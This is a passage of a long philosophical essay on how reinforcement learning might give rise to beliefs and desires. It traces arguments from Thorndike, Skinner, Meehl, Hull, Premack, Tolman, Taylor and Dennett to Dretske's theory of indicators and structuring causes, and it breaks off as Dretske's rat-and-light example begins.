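# How reinforcement could give rise to beliefs and desires

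## Beliefs, desires and reinforcement: what has to be explained

When people explain what someone does, they most often cite beliefs and desires. If Fred gets up from the living room and walks into the kitchen, the explanation might be that he wanted a drink and believed he could get one there. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, use this example to introduce the work of the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that beliefs and desires come to influence behaviour through reinforcement. Reinforcement is a kind of learning in which a consequence of behaviour makes that behaviour more likely in similar circumstances. For example, a hungry rat presses a lever more often when pressing it produces food. On Dretske's proposal, the consequences of Fred's past behaviour gave his belief and desire their influence over what he does in roughly the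 same way.

A standing objection is that an outcome seems to reinforce behaviour only in a creature that already wants it. If so, explaining that desire by reinforcement would be circular.

### What the belief and the desire each do

If Fred had wanted a drink but believed there was none in the kitchen, he would have stayed on the sofa or looked somewhere else. Believing there was a drink in the kitchen wouldn't have made him get up if he had wanted a nap instead. Since neither the belief nor the desire is enough to make him act, philosophers commonly define desire partly in terms of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out the most widely held theory, that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about.

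The definition has to mention belief, because otherwise a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Even so, it counts some states as desires that are not, as the philosopher Dennis Stampe showed with the example of a nervous tennis player. The player believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and this belief makes him prone to serve that way, but he does not want to double fault. Some philosophers reply that a desire is a state whose function is to bring about its object, whereas it is no part of a belief's function to produce double faults. That seems right, but the notion of a function then needs explaining. Other theories tie desire to pleasure, to judgements of goodness or to attention. Even philosophers sympathetic to the standard picture find gaps in it. Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, thinks it gets much right about decisions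 but misses the part that pleasure and displeasure play in nearly all of them.

Many desires have an obvious origin. Fred wants to open the fridge because he believes the beer is in it, and he would stop wanting to if he learned that the beer was on the table. This desire is derived, meaning that he has it because he believes one thing leads to another that he already wants. A chain of derived desires has to end in something Fred wants for its own sake, and that desire must have a different origin. Some underived desires, such as those for food and water, may be innate. Others plainly are not innate. In the encyclopedia's example, Ben wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win, and he wants this for its own sake.

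The content of a belief or desire is what it is about. The content of Fred's belief is that there is a drink in the kitchen. The content of his desire, called its goal content, is the outcome that would satisfy it. Contents can be very specific. As Lockery and Stich point out, Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person for him to marry, but did not believe that his mother would be, although Jocasta was his mother. Desires can be just as specific. If Nora wants tea, drinking a cup soon would presumably satisfy her, but owning a cup she never drinks would not.

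Beliefs have content, so they can be wrong, and this possibility of error is hard to explain. Suppose that a mental state is about whatever causes it. Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Because the fox caused her belief, the theory implies that the belief was about cats or small foxes, and so Joan was right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to simple causal theories because they turn mistakes like this into truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) concludes that explaining how error is possible and explaining what fixes content are a single task.

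If the beer has run out, Fred's belief is false, but his desire is merely unsatisfied. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Elizabeth Anscombe (1998) summarises the classic illustration, from her book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The shopper corrects a mismatch between his list and the basket by changing the basket, while the detective corrects one by changing the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's.

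The literal meaning of the comparison is less clear. Some philosophers take it to mean that beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. Others take it to mean that the world tends to cause true beliefs and desires tend to bring about a world that satisfies them. A theory built on learning can explain these causal relations more easily than it can explain an "ought". Attempts to get anything like an "ought" from such a theory usually rely on the notion of function.

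### Rats, levers and functions

The textbook case of reinforcement is operant conditioning, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner made into a research programme. *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Chomsky 1959) describes the basic set-up. A rat is in a box with a bar on one wall. When the rat presses the bar, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat soon presses more often. If pellets come only when a light flashes, the rat comes to press only when the light flashes. A reinforcer is an event that reinforces the behaviour it follows, in this case the arrival of a pellet. If the pellets stop for good, the rat gradually stops pressing.

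Reinforcement doesn't require the animal to understand why food arrives. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; put online by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), Skinner describes what happens when a pigeon gets a little food every fifteen seconds regardless of what it is doing. Whatever the bird was doing when the food came becomes more likely, even though it didn't produce the food, so the bird is more likely to be doing the same thing when the next food comes. Pigeons trained like this end up bowing, or hopping from one foot to the other.

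Whether a trained rat believes or wants anything is a further question. Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, considers a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. If one simple mechanism links the nearness of a fly to the movement of the tongue, then saying that the chameleon wants to eat the fly, and thinks this is the way to do it, adds nothing to a description of the mechanism. Bennett argues that such talk is worthwhile when many different mechanisms underlie the same pattern. A theory that builds beliefs and desires out of reinforcement therefore has to do more than explain how the lever press became frequent. It also has to identify what in the rat is the belief and what is the desire, and explain why those are the right words.

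Most such theories use the notion of function. A thing's function, in the sense they need, is what it is supposed to do, and it can fail to do it. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a gland too damaged to secrete any still has that function but is malfunctioning. A function therefore differs from a mere disposition, which the damaged gland has lost. If a belief is a state with the function of registering some condition in the world, it can still have that function when it registers wrongly, so Joan's state can be about cats even when it responds to a fox.

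Artefacts get their functions from people. The bimetallic strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, and an engineer wired it to the furnace for that reason, which gave it the function of indicating temperature. Lockery and Stich note that this example leaves the engineer's own beliefs and goals unexplained. The most common view of organs is that their function is the effect for which natural selection favoured organs of that kind. Several philosophers, including Dretske, have argued that learning can confer functions too. If any such account is to explain where content comes from in the first place, the functions must not depend on anything that already has content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The worry about reinforcement amounts to the suspicion that learned functions fail this condition.

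### Why look to reinforcement at all

Fred goes to the kitchen to get a drink, which he may never have if someone has emptied the fridge. Even if he does get it, the drink is in the future, so it can't cause him to go. Skinner argued that a man behaves as he does because of the consequences that followed similar behaviour in the past, and past consequences can be causes in the ordinary sense. He explained evolved behaviour in the same way. A spider builds a web because similar behaviour fed earlier spiders, not because the web will catch food.

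Skinner later argued in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) that natural selection and the shaping of an individual's behaviour are examples of one kind of causation, found only in living things and the machines they make. According to a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 12* (2017), neither needs a prior design or purpose. This is most of the idea's appeal. An engineer wired up the thermostat, but nothing inside the rat plays the engineer's part. An experimenter arranges when the pellets drop, but outside the laboratory the environment determines which behaviour is rewarded, and nobody has to intend the result.

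Skinner wanted to get rid of goals. He wrote that when a man opens drawers and lifts up books to find his glasses, there is no current goal to take into account, only a history in which such movements turned up glasses. Dretske and those who followed him accept that past consequences shape behavior, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion about goals. If past consequences explain why some state inside Fred now controls his movements, perhaps they also explain what makes that state a desire for a drink. Fred's desire and the history that produced it both come before the drink, so no future event has to cause his movements.

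### Three forms of the circularity worry

Suppose we explain a creature's desire for food by saying that food once reinforced its behaviour. It is natural to ask why food was reinforcing, and to answer that the creature wanted food. This exchange leads to at least three different objections, which are easy to confuse.

The definitional form concerns the meaning of "reinforcer". If the word just means "wanted outcome", then explaining desire by reinforcement assumes the wanting it is meant to explain. Skinner defined reinforcers without referring to wants: "the only defining characteristic of a reinforcing stimulus is that it reinforces." The test of whether an event is a reinforcer is to make it follow some behaviour and see whether the behaviour becomes more frequent. Skinner saw nothing circular in classifying events by their effects, but he agreed that it would be circular to then say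 that an event strengthens behaviour *because* it is reinforcing.

Chomsky made two complaints about this definition, and only the second threatens a theory that explains desire by reinforcement. The first was that the definition makes Skinner's basic law a tautology, since the law then amounts to the claim that behaviour gets stronger when it is followed by something that strengthens it. Chomsky accepted that the definition was perfectly appropriate for laboratory work on how the timing and frequency of reinforcement affect behaviour, and a tautology, though uninformative, doesn't presuppose any wants. The second complaint was that outside the laboratory, Skinner's "X is reinforced by Y" became a cover term for "X wants Y" or "X likes Y". For example, Skinner counted a writer as reinforced by readers who might live centuries later. Those readers cannot act on the writer, so it is hard to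 see what "reinforced" could mean here except that the writer hopes for them. Reinforcement in this sense cannot explain desires, because it already assumes them.

The causal form would remain even if everyone agreed on a test for reinforcers that did not refer to wanting. It may be that nothing passes the test unless the animal is already motivated towards it. Skinner's pigeons were hungry, and he said that he could not have demonstrated operant conditioning otherwise. Something in the birds before training made food able to reinforce, and if it was a desire for food, the training did not create that desire.

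Hunger could matter while an animal learns, or only later, when it does what it has learned. Skinner reported that the size of food's reinforcing effect may not depend on how deprived a pigeon is, but that how often the pigeon responds afterwards certainly does; a trained pigeon that is not hungry does not respond. So a sated animal's failure to respond does not show that wanting is necessary for learning.

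The objection also depends on what hunger is. Psychologists call such states drives, meaning bodily needs that affect behaviour. If a drive is a condition like low blood sugar, it can precede all learning without being a desire, and the objection fails. Matthen (2023) argues instead that hunger is a pure, underived desire to eat. But the objector also needs evidence of motivation besides the learning itself. As Chomsky noted, a drive that psychologists infer only from the fact that learning took place does not explain the learning, so appealing to one is as empty as the tautology it is supposed to improve on.

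The content form grants both earlier points, that reinforcers can be defined independently and that they can work in creatures that want nothing beforehand. Training has left the rat with a state that drives it to the lever, and this state is supposed to be a desire for something. Each successful press brought a pellet, along with a taste, some chewing and, a little later, a fuller stomach. If these always came together, the history of reinforcement is the same whichever of them one picks as the object of the desire. But a tasteless meal delivered by tube would satisfy a desire for a fuller stomach and not a desire for the taste. Saying that the real reinforcer was the outcome the rat was after assumes the content of the desire instead of deriving it.

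Human desires make the difficulty worse, since people want things that have never happened to them. A fan can want the Blue Jackets to succeed this year, which is a different event from any of their past successes, and someone can long for a country she has never visited. Reinforcement works through events that have occurred, so the proposal needs a further step to explain how it could produce desires for outcomes that have not.

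An answer to one of these objections may not help with the others. Psychologists' long argument over how to identify a reinforcer is relevant mainly to the definitional form. The answer to the causal form depends on what makes food reinforcing, which involves evolution and the brain's reward system. For the content form, the most informative experiments change the value of an outcome after training and then observe what the animal does.

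## 1898 to 1975: does a reinforcer have to be wanted?

In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike reported experiments in which he shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food in sight outside. A cat could open the door by one simple act, such as clawing a loop of wire or pressing a lever. Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at every gap, for as long as eight or ten minutes, until they happened to work the mechanism. Thorndike timed each escape. Cat 12 took 160 seconds to get out of a box with a loop hanging at the front. Its next four times were 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds, and from the sixteenth trial on it never took more than ten.

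The act could have nothing to do with opening a door. Thorndike released some cats whenever they licked themselves, and they came to lick as soon as he put them in the box. Over many trials the lick shrank to little more than a turn of the head. He concluded that the cats instinctively tried various movements, one happened to succeed, and the pleasure that followed stamped it in, without the cats working anything out.

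Thorndike later named this principle the law of effect, and by Hearst's reckoning it dominated theories of learning for 30 to 40 years. The standard statement, in Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911), is that when an animal makes several responses to a situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and discomfort weakens the connection. Because timing matters, Thorndike thought a cat would almost certainly never learn to turn a button that opened the door only after five hundred seconds.

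Thorndike did not want to rely on the animal's feelings, so he defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one the animal makes no effort to escape and will often act to reach or prolong. He did not mean that the animal has a goal, although the definition sounds that way. He rejected the popular doctrine that needing a certain behaviour helps to produce it. In his view, a difficulty is only a stimulus, and relief from it strengthens whatever connection happened to bring the relief.

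Even so, the definition is awkward. A cat in its first box hasn't yet learned an act that reliably gets it the food. If the sign of satisfaction is that the animal does things to attain the state, that sign will often appear only after the learning that satisfaction was supposed to explain. The other sign, that the animal does nothing to avoid the state, is available earlier, but a cat does nothing to avoid many things that would be useless as rewards.

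### Meehl's Martian

Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, turned this into a charge of circularity. Experimenters can usually find out what satisfies an animal only by seeing what it learns from, so they cannot cite the satisfaction as the cause of the learning. A hostile critic, he wrote, could reduce the definition to "The animal does what it does because it does it". Postman thought this criticism was probably not quite fair, but he also thought the law was a truism without an independent account of satisfaction.

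The American psychologist Paul Meehl, in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), replied that "circular" has two ordinary meanings and neither applies. A definition is circular when it uses the term it defines. Meehl's working definition of a reinforcer was a stimulus that increases the later strength of the responses it follows, and anyone can understand "stimulus", "response" and "strength" without knowing about reinforcement. A proof is circular when it assumes its conclusion, but psychologists were testing the law by experiment, not trying to prove it. That left a vague feeling that the law followed from the definition. To remove it, Meehl built the law up from observations and kept track of which steps were definitions and which might turn out false.

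His observer is a Martian who has never felt a need or a satisfaction, except perhaps curiosity. The Martian watches a rat run through a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between left and right. At first the rat turns each way about equally often, and later it turns right nearly every time. Turning right twists the rat's body to the right. It also brings the rat closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, and leads it into a knotty wooden box that holds a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter, since the rat develops no preference without them.

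So far the Martian has a law about one response in one place. He calls any stimulus that figures in such a law a reinforcer, a definition that leaves open whether there are any. He then tries the seeds after other responses and finds that they also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and marble-rolling. After testing other reinforcers in the same way, he generalises that whatever strengthens one learnable response will strengthen all of them. Meehl named this the Weak Law of Effect. A response is learnable if experience of any sort can strengthen it, so the term does not presuppose reinforcement. Meehl's Strong Law of Effect adds that learning never strengthens a response without a reinforcer of this general kind.

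Either law could be false. Someone might find a stimulus that strengthens right turns but not lever presses, in rats that can learn both. If nobody does, an experimenter who has seen seeds work in the maze can predict that they will work at the lever, and can later cite the seeds to explain the pressing. Meehl compared this to saying that a door keeps closing because it has a spring on the other side. That explanation is not circular, even though people had to find out by experiment what springs do.

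This answers the definitional form of the circularity worry, because an observer with no concept of wanting can identify reinforcers and use them to make predictions.

The Martian next discovers that on some days the seeds have almost no effect, and that the best predictor of this is how long ago the rat last ate. Meehl therefore wrote the feeding schedule into the law, so that the reinforcer is sunflower seeds for a rat that has eaten nothing for 23 hours. A feeding schedule is not a desire, but it presumably matters because it makes the rat hungry, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to explain desire by reinforcement. Meehl left the role of hunger open. He argued that psychologists discover an animal's needs by seeing what strengthens its behaviour, but the needs may still be part of what causes the strengthening. His argument does not address this causal form of the worry.

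### Why does food reinforce?

Thorndike had proposed that nerve cells keep the connections that favour their own life processes, such as absorbing food and excreting waste, and weaken the connections that hinder them. This would explain why people take to morphine, which harms the person but, he supposed, does not harm the neurones at the time. On this hypothesis, nothing in the animal has to want anything. He called it provisional, and he had no measurements of neurones to support it.

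Clark Hull, a leading learning theorist of the 1930s and 1940s, looked to the needs of the whole body. In his 1936 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Hull granted that organisms "strive for goals or values". He hoped to derive the striving from principles that did not mention it. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943) his central principle was drive reduction, on which a response grows stronger when a fall in some need or drive closely follows it. Food reinforces because it reduces hunger. Each reinforced trial adds to what Hull called habit strength, closing a fixed fraction of the gap that remains below a ceiling. The rat's tendency to respond is then a product:

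tendency to respond = habit strength × drive

Hunger has two roles in Hull's theory. A fall in hunger builds the habit, and the rat's hunger at a later time determines how vigorously it acts on that habit. Hull multiplies habit strength by drive, so a well-trained rat that has just eaten ignores the lever because its drive is low. Neither role requires a desire for food. Drive energises whatever habits the rat has and isn't directed at anything. If Hull had been right, the causal form of the worry would have had a simple answer, because the condition that precedes learning would be a bodily need and not a desire.

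But he was committed to the testable prediction that a substance that relieves no need should not reinforce. Saccharin is sweet but has no nutritional value. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats would learn to run to a saccharin solution, even though it left them as hungry as before. The sweetness did not lose its power to reinforce as it kept arriving without food. It should have if, as a defender of drive reduction could argue, sweetness was an acquired reward that rats liked because sweet things had fed them in the past. Later experimenters worried that the water in the solution might be the reinforcer, so they used dry pellets of saccharin and purified clay. They saw no sign of the effect fading after 250 runs down a runway.

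Nutrition can reinforce without taste, too. *Ingestive Classics* (Sclafani, 2016) describes a 1968 experiment in which Garvin Holman let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes, then infused a nutritious liquid directly into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer that flavour, although they had never tasted the nutritious liquid. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found that taste alone made animals prefer a food and consume more of it, but reinforced their behaviour much less than sucrose did and did not lead them to respond more over time. So Hull was wrong that reinforcement always requires a reduction in a bodily need, though such a reduction often contributes. Since taste and nourishment can each reinforce, we can meaningfully ask which one a rat trained with pellets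 wants.

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported an experiment that used electric current instead of food as the reinforcer. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and wired up a lever so that pressing it delivered a current, which relieved no known need. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region deep in the forebrain, pressed the lever repeatedly. One pressed it more than 7,500 times in twelve hours, and nearly stopped when the experimenters cut off the current.

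These rats are unlikely to have wanted electrical stimulation before they had ever received any. The objector can say that they already wanted something the current gave them, perhaps pleasure. That may be true, but it needs evidence other than the pressing. The objector can instead say that the current activated the same circuits as food does, but then what existed beforehand was a feature of the brain's wiring, and calling that a desire needs a further argument.

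A defender of Hull could always add another drive to the list. Meehl foresaw that the list would keep growing, since rats will press a lever to turn off a light, and a colleague's preliminary experiments suggested that they would even press to hear the click of an empty food dispenser. If the only evidence that a rat needs to hear clicks is that it learns to press for them, the need doesn't explain the learning, as Chomsky said of drives.

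### Running for water and drinking for exercise

David Premack gave up looking for a special property that reinforcers share. He treated reinforcers as activities, such as eating rather than food, and proposed that an activity will reinforce any other activity that an animal is less likely to do when it is free to do either.

Premack published the best-known test in 1962, using rats, a running wheel and a drinking tube. When the rats had water all day but could use the wheel for only an hour, they ran for about five and a half minutes of that hour and drank for about half a minute. He then locked the wheel so that the rats had to drink to release it, and they drank more. He also reversed the arrangement, giving them the wheel all day and water for only an hour. In that hour they drank for about four minutes and ran for about one. When they had to run to get the water, they ran more. Drinking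 was the reinforced behaviour in the first arrangement and the reinforcer in the second.

Premack's rule is a problem for the Weak Law of Effect. If a rat's deprivation is held fixed, the rule predicts that running will strengthen a less probable activity, such as drinking, but not a more probable one. Meehl had said that exceptions would not matter much as long as psychologists could specify them, and Premack had proposed a way to specify them.

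William Timberlake and James Allison argued in 1974 that probability was the wrong thing to compare. On their account, called response deprivation, an activity reinforces when the experimenter's terms would hold it below its usual level. Suppose that a rat with free access to both runs for 300 seconds in an hour and drinks for 60. An experimenter now demands ten seconds of running for each second of drinking. If the rat ran for its usual 300 seconds, it would earn only 30 seconds of drinking, half its usual amount, so it should run more. Let I be the amount of the required activity that earns an amount C of the other, and let O<sub>I</sub> and O<sub>C</sub> be the amounts of each that the animal does when free. Reinforcement should occur when

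I / C > O<sub>I</sub> / O<sub>C</sub>

In the example, 10/1 is greater than 300/60. If the experimenter instead demands one second of drinking for each second of running, the usual 60 seconds of drinking would earn only 60 seconds of running. Since 1/1 is greater than 60/300, drinking should now increase. Either activity can therefore reinforce the other without any change in the rat's initial thirst. The less probable activity can even reinforce the more probable one, which Premack's rule excludes. Allison and Timberlake found, for example, that rats drank more of a saccharin solution they favoured to get one they favoured less.

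Both rules avoid Postman's charge, since both make predictions from something the experimenter measures before training starts. It is less clear whether they avoid assuming that the rat wants anything. An economist would say that the free-choice hour reveals the rat's preferences. Timberlake and Allison could answer that it reveals only how the rat divides its time, and that an inborn routine might produce the same division as a set of desires. The running and drinking data fit either description. Both rules also take the rat's five minutes of running as given, without explaining why it runs at all. Later need-based models of reward take up that kind of question.

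### Learning a maze without food

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought his colleagues were confusing what an animal learns with what it does. In 1930 he and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze, one trial a day. According to Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, one group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12, after finding food only once, the third group did as well as the rats that had found it every day.

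The law of effect has trouble explaining such a sudden change. Under this law, one meal at the end of a run should strengthen the turns the rat made on that run, including the wrong ones, and the last few turns most of all. It is hard to see how one meal could produce overnight the improvement that had taken the other rats ten meals. The natural explanation is that the late-fed rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food but had little reason to use it until they were fed. According to Ormrod (2008), Tolman concluded that animals can learn without showing it in their behaviour.

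Defenders of reinforcement can reply that something in the maze, perhaps getting out of it, may have been mildly reinforcing, since the rats that never found food also improved, though Macmillan's *Latent Learning* notes that it was "not by much" over 17 days. Meehl, discussing an earlier experiment of the same kind, pointed out that even his Strong Law is compatible with the result, because the big drop in errors does follow a reinforcement. A follower of Hull could add that early weak reinforcement makes a habit grow faster once strong reinforcement arrives. This is possible, but the extra assumption needs support from other experiments. Tolman and Honzik did not show that learning can occur with no reinforcement at all, but they made it very unlikely that food has to stamp in each correct turn.

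What the rats learned in those ten days was much like a belief. It registered the maze's layout, and it affected their route once there was food at the end. This is a problem for a theory that reinforcement creates such states, but not for a theory that reinforcement only gives them control over movement, because the food on day 11 could have done that. Later experiments changed the value of an outcome after training, which tested more directly whether rats use what they know about the outcome.

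Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman's famous later paper on cognitive maps continued an argument among behaviourists about what their theories should contain, rather than refuting behaviourism from within.

### Taylor and Dennett

On the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's account in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), an animal does B for the sake of a goal G when B occurs because the situation is one in which G requires B. No future event has to cause the behaviour, and whether a rat must go round a barrier to reach food is as observable as whether a light is on. The question is whether psychologists can replace every law of this form with one that does not mention the goal. Taylor argued from the behaviourists' difficulties that they had failed to do so with laws connecting stimuli and responses.

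Part of the difficulty is saying what counts as a response. D. A. Macfarlane reported in 1930 that rats that had learned a maze by swimming through it could then run it correctly, though running uses quite different movements. If reinforcement strengthened a single response that covers both, the obvious description of that response is "going to where the food is", which mentions the goal. Thorndike's definition of satisfaction had a similar problem.

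In *Brainstorms* (1978), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a man who hands his wallet to a robber when asked, though nobody has ever robbed him before. Skinner would have to say that something similar in the man's past reinforced handing over wallets. But his past may contain no wallets and no guns, and when people threatened him before, apologising may have worked. The relevant past episodes are similar because they taught him how to stay out of danger, and this describes them by what he came to believe. Foxall (2008), in *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, agrees that behaviourists predict and control behaviour well, but complains that when they explain complex behaviour, they either slip into talk of beliefs and desires or assume that a suitable learning history must exist.

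Still, the failure of stimulus–response laws would not show that purposive behavior has no underlying mechanism that can be described without mentioning goals. Dennett's chess-playing computer is a good counterexample. We can correctly explain why it didn't move its rook by citing what it was trying to protect, and we can predict its next move in the same way. An engineer can also explain the move by the program and the circuits, without mentioning any goal, and this doesn't make the first explanation false. Taylor treated the question as one for evidence to settle, so he could not rule out such a mechanism in advance. His argument still implies that any theory of this kind must explain why reinforcement so often makes an animal better at reaching something, by whatever movements will work, and not merely more likely to repeat a movement.

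Dennett also thought the behaviourists were partly right. His 1975 essay "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", reprinted in the same book, starts from the point that psychology must explain intelligence without putting an intelligent agent in charge of the brain. Darwin had explained apparent design in nature without assuming a designer, and the law of effect has the same form. An animal's responses vary more or less arbitrarily, and reinforcers mechanically select the useful ones.

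Natural selection can also supply the reinforcers. Suppose that in some creatures certain inner events make whatever behaviour preceded them more likely. Creatures in which the wrong things set off these events do badly. In a few, by chance, the events normally follow food, water or sex, and these creatures leave more offspring. No ancestor had to want food before food could reinforce its behaviour. Dennett offers this as speculation, but it is a coherent answer to the causal form of the worry. It is better than Hull's answer because it allows for saccharin, whose sweet taste could reinforce on its own if sweet things had usually been nourishing.

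Creatures like this still have to learn by doing, which is slow and sometimes fatal. Dennett therefore imagines descendants with an inner selector that can reject a plan before they act on it. This "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", a phrase he takes from Karl Popper. He finds the same arrangement in the artificial intelligence of the time, where many programs generated candidate solutions and then tested them.

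He then argues that all genuine learning must work like this, by variation and selection. When a system learns, it acquires a new design, and the information in that design has to come from somewhere. If a programmer supplies all of it, the system has not redesigned itself. If the old design already guaranteed the change, the system has merely developed, as a caterpillar does. Otherwise, something arbitrary must contribute, either from within the system or from its surroundings. But arbitrary contributions will tend to improve the system only if its old design can reject the bad ones.

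Dennett's argument is weak when the contribution comes from the surroundings. A rat that wanders through a maze and records its layout doesn't seem to be trying out layouts and discarding those that fail. Dennett would say that the rat's existing design selects from the stimulation that happens to reach it. But anything that responds to some inputs and not others selects in that sense, so his conclusion would bear little resemblance to the law of effect. If he means selection among alternatives by their results, Tolman and Honzik's rats look like an exception. He can reply that natural selection built the rat's ability to record mazes. That is plausible, but it concerns the origin of the ability and not how the rat learns this maze.

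Dennett also suggests that if selection favours a type of brain state because of the role such states normally play in controlling behaviour, that role gives them meaning, and they can count as maps, beliefs or preferences. He does not say how the role would determine exactly what a state means. For example, a state that reliably steers a rat to sunflower seeds might be about the seeds, food in general or the right-hand arm of the maze.

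## 1988: how learning could turn an internal state into a belief

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske tried to show how a state's role in controlling movement could give it a definite meaning. He came to this through a problem about how beliefs could cause behavior. When Fred walks to the kitchen for a beer, nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and neuroscientists could in principle trace the whole chain of causes from his brain to his feet. If their account is complete, it is hard to see what his belief about the beer could add to the explanation.

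Even if the belief is a state of Fred's brain, and therefore one of the steps leading to his walk, that state might cause the walk through its electrical and chemical properties alone, whatever it was about. Dretske compared this to a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect" (quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*). Nonsense syllables at the same pitch and volume would have broken the glass too. Young (2012), in *Grounding Mental Content*, imagines that the words happened to be an order to the glass to break. It would be superstition to explain the breakage by citing the order, and Dretske wanted to show that we don't make the same mistake when we explain Fred's walk by citing his belief.

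According to *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010), Dretske started from the view, often associated with the American philosopher Donald Davidson, that reasons explain behaviour by causing it, rather than the view that they only justify it. So he needed a case in which what a state is about affects what the state does.

### Behaviour as a process

If someone else lifts Fred's arm, Fred hasn't done anything, but if he raises it himself, the cause of the movement is inside him. Dretske therefore identified behaviour with the process of an internal state, C, causing a bodily movement, M. On this view, a rat's lever press is the process of some internal state making its paw descend, rather than the paw's descent itself.

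Dretske supported this with cases in which the result of an act comes some time after the act. Suppose an assassin shoots someone on 12 October and the victim dies on 15 October. The killing can't have been over on the 12th, because the victim was still alive, and it seems odd to date it to the 15th, when the assassin did nothing. Dretske concluded that the killing is the whole process from the shot to the death. Young objects that this argument does not apply to simple acts such as waving a hand, which look like single events.

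That is a fair criticism of the definition, but the theory depends on the difference between asking why M happened and asking why C causes M, not on what we call behaviour. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, agrees with Dretske that explaining why an arm rose differs from explaining why someone raised it, but rejects the conclusion Dretske draws.

### Triggering and structuring causes

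When a room cools to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, a bimetallic strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, which turns on the furnace. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that starts the process. The strip turns on the furnace rather than the washing machine because somebody once ran wires from the thermostat to the furnace. Dretske called the wiring a structuring cause because it set up the system so that this trigger produces this result.

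Lockery and Stich describe a visit to a friend whose garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The visitors could learn everything about the thermostat's strip, the circuit and the motor and still wonder whether their friend had wired the thermostat to the door to cool the house, to let the dog out or as a joke.

A structuring cause is an ordinary cause. As Ludwig points out, the electrician's work was the triggering cause of the thermostat's connection to the furnace.

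Dretske also applied the distinction to people. In his example, a duke stands up because the queen has entered the room. Her entrance triggers a state in him that represents it, and that state makes him stand. We can still ask why the state makes him stand rather than do something else. Dretske held that when we explain behaviour by someone's reasons, we are always looking for a structuring cause of this kind.

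*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that "because" means something different in the duke's case than in the thermostat's. Of the two cases, Dutch speakers can use *doordat* only for the thermostat's and *aangezien* only for the duke's. But they can use *omdat* for both, so the Dutch words don't settle whether a reason can be a cause.

If Dretske is right, neuroscientists can fully explain what triggers Fred's movements without making his belief irrelevant, because the belief helps explain why those triggers produce the movements they do. But Dretske still had to show that what a state is about can be a structuring cause. It can be one indirectly in the thermostat, because the engineer chose the strip for its response to temperature. Dretske looked for a similar case that didn't involve an engineer.

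### Indicators and their jobs

He began with indication. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains that one thing indicates another if it occurs only when the other does, and this dependence is no accident. Smoke indicates fire, and the rings of a tree indicate how it grew. Ludwig gives the stricter formula: C indicates F if, given certain fixed background conditions,

probability of F given C = 1

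The background conditions can be local. Dretske's doorbell indicates that someone is at the door because, in his neighbourhood, it wouldn't ring otherwise. In a neighbourhood where animals often lean on the buttons, a ringing bell would not indicate a visitor. Indication doesn't require anyone to notice the connection, so a tree's rings would indicate its age even if nobody ever cut it down.

Indication can therefore exist in a world without minds, which makes it a suitable ingredient for a theory of belief. But unlike a belief, it can't be wrong. If a prankster makes rabbit tracks in the snow, the tracks don't falsely indicate a rabbit, because they don't indicate a rabbit at all. Indication is also less specific than belief. A car's fuel gauge indicates the amount of fuel, but also the current in its wires and the strength of a magnetic field near its pointer.

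Dretske dealt with both difficulties by adding a function. The gauge represents the fuel because its job is to indicate the fuel, not the current. If the pointer sticks at "full" while the tank empties, the gauge is failing at its job and misrepresents the amount of fuel.

But people who already had beliefs gave the gauge its function, as they did the thermostat. In an essay that Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes, Dretske compares a theory of thought to a recipe, and says a cake recipe can't list a cake as an ingredient. He rules out other people's thoughts as ingredients too. So he needed indicators to acquire functions without anyone assigning them, and he thought they do so when an animal learns.

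### What happens to the rat

In experiments like Skinner's, a hungry rat gets pellets by pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. F stands for the light being on.

Before training, the rat can already see the light. Some state of its visual system, C, occurs when the light is on and not otherwise, so C indicates F. The rat also presses the lever now and then as it explores, but C doesn't cause these presses.

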